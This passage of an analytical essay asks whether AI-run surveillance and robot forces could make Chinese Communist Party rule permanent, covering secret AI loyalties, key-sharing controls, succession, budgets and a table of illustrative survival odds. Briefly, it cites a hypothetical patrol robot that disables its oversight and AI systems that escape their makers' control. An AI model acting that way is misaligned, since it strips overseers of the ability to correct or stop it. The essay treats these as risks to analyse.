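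### Whose orders the machines follow

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, developers could build in secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. The first would help a dictator, but the other two threaten him as well as society. In Zhengzhou, five people were enough to turn the health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red. A similar group that controlled a robot army could use it against the leadership.

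A ruler could protect himself by dividing control, for example by requiring any three of five officials to approve an order to fire. This would prevent a single traitor from starting a coup, but it would also let three officials block an order to fire on a crowd, restoring the human refusal that the machines were supposed to remove. If he kept the only key himself, officials could not block his orders, but anyone who stole the key or forced him to use it would control the whole army.

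The machines may also do things that nobody ordered. Weber imagines a patrol robot that learns to cut corners and disables its oversight because it classifies an officer's instructions as inefficient, which he calls robotic corruption. Tests could find some such faults, but rare situations are the hardest to test, and a ruler might order his machines to fire on a huge crowd only once. Human units can fail separately, but robots that run the same software share its faults, so one bad update could stop the entire force at once.

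Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers will learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals it is given. If they don't, the Party's rule could end because its AI systems stop obeying it. This would not necessarily help the public, because a system that had escaped the Party's control might be harder to remove than the Party.

### Can growth pay the bill?

The third step is easier to defend. China's public security budget was equal to about 5.4 per cent of government spending in 2025. If AI raised government spending by 10 per cent a year, spending would be 2.6 times as high after ten years. The security budget could double in that time and still fall to 4.2 per cent of the total. The state could therefore afford much more control even if AI did not make it cheaper.

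Growth on this scale is far from certain, and its effect on protest also depends on who receives the income. If AI makes companies rich while millions of people lose their jobs, the state will have more money but also face more grievances. It could use some of the money to support the unemployed. But a government that gets its taxes from the output of machines depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. A wealthy state could then neglect the causes of protest for a long time.

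Weber writes that if the Party stops delivering prosperity, no number of robots, drones and cameras will contain the unrest. Iran is evidence against so strong a claim. Its economy collapsed, people protested in every province, and the government contained them with human forces alone. A poor regime can survive if it keeps paying its security forces. It would struggle more if its security depended on chips, spare parts and electricity that it could no longer buy.

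### Succession and rival states

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, predates modern AI but identifies two obstacles to permanent rule that AI would have to overcome. One is succession, since the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed the most extreme controls. The other is the existence of freer and richer countries, which can defeat a totalitarian state in war or make its own elite lose faith in the system.

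Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remained. He acknowledged that these were guesses, but they show how much his worry depended on the absence of rival countries.

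AI could make succession easier, because a system that follows a leader's written instructions can keep following them after he dies. But the instructions have to name an heir. If the machines obey whoever holds the office of Party leader, rivals have even more reason to fight over that office. If they obey the dead leader's stated wishes, someone must decide what he would have wanted in situations he did not foresee. AGI might settle such questions consistently, but the heirs would then have to accept its decisions, so it would in effect rule them.

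Succession does not always endanger a regime. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba replaced him on 8 March, and by October the government had withstood months of attacks, according to Reuters. An ordinary human institution handled the succession during a war, without AI to preserve the founder's goals.

Rival states are a more serious problem for the argument. Finnveden and colleagues' figure of millions of years applies only to an institution backed by most of the world's powers, and China alone doesn't meet that condition. A robot police force could help the Party against its own citizens, but it would not protect the Party from a stronger foreign army or a cyberattack on the robots. The argument for permanence therefore depends on obedient machines and on either a dominant state or an agreement among the great powers.

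### Four outcomes

How long AI-supported rule could last depends on whether control becomes cheap and whether it still needs human agents. The table uses invented risks to show how these two factors interact. The yearly chance that mutiny or uprising ends the regime is 1 per cent if it needs human forces and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The yearly chance that it falls because it runs out of money is 1 per cent if control is costly and 0.2 per cent if it is cheap. Coups, lost wars and failed successions add another 1 per cent a year in every case. The last column shows how long it takes for the chance that the regime has fallen to reach 50 per cent.

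| Control | Human agents | Total yearly risk | Even chance of surviving for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Needed | 3.0% | 23 years |
| Cheap | Needed | 2.2% | 31 years |
| Costly | Not needed | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Cheap | Not needed | 1.3% | 53 years |

**Costly control with human agents** is closest to China and Iran today. The regime has to keep its forces paid and loyal. It can survive many protests, but a financial crisis that leaves police without wages would also threaten their loyalty.

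**Cheap control with human agents** is the most that better cameras, phone tracking and language models could achieve on their own. The state could watch more people for less money, and might have fewer large protests to put down because it stopped more of them early. In a crisis, though, its survival would still depend on whether the police and the army obeyed.

**Control without human agents could still be costly**, as in a rich state with an expensive robot force. Such a regime would have little to fear from mutiny, but it would depend on its revenue and suppliers. An embargo on chips could therefore threaten its rule as a mutiny does now.

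Cheap control without human agents is the most durable outcome, but the regime still has only an even chance of lasting 53 years because the other risks remain. If machines made coups easier and raised those other risks from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the figure would fall to 30 years, slightly less than for cheap control with human agents. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a total risk of about 0.07 per cent a year, and removing the danger of mutiny still leaves the risk far above that.

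These figures are for one regime, but authoritarian rule can outlast any one regime. A general who turned a robot army on the Party leadership would probably keep the army. If nine in ten of the coups, lost wars and failed successions brought in another dictator, the last outcome would give authoritarian rule an even chance of lasting about 170 years. The public would gain little from plots within the elite, and would no longer have soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

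### Enduring inside the trap

The stability maintenance trap makes control expensive and leaves grievances unresolved, but a regime can tolerate both for a long time. If China's security budget kept growing by 2.4 per cent a year and total government spending by 1 per cent, as they have recently, security's share of spending would double to 10.8 per cent in about 50 years. That would be a heavy burden, but a government could adjust long before then, for instance by cutting other services.

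Authoritarian rule can last while grievances persist, as long as the grievances stay separate. Homeowners in one city and unpaid builders in another have different opponents, and most of them want money or a fair hearing, not a new government. The authorities can pay some of them and frighten others. Payoffs encourage more disputes, but none of these threatens the Party on its own.

Weber cites research showing that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than those that do not. But wealthy and well-organised regimes are better able to buy the technology and more likely to survive anyway, so this does not show that the technology is the cause. He also notes that Soviet communism lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, and that China's communist state has now passed that age. The Chinese state had reached its sixties before AI surveillance became widespread, so it did not need AI to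 survive that long.

A regime that survives inside the trap can still fall suddenly. Yu Jianrong warned that rigid stability looks firm until it breaks, and this applies to the elite as much as to the public. OSW noted that Iran's elite stayed united in January, but it also cited reports that people linked to the regime were moving large sums abroad. Officials who prepare to leave may keep obeying orders for years, until they think the regime is about to lose.
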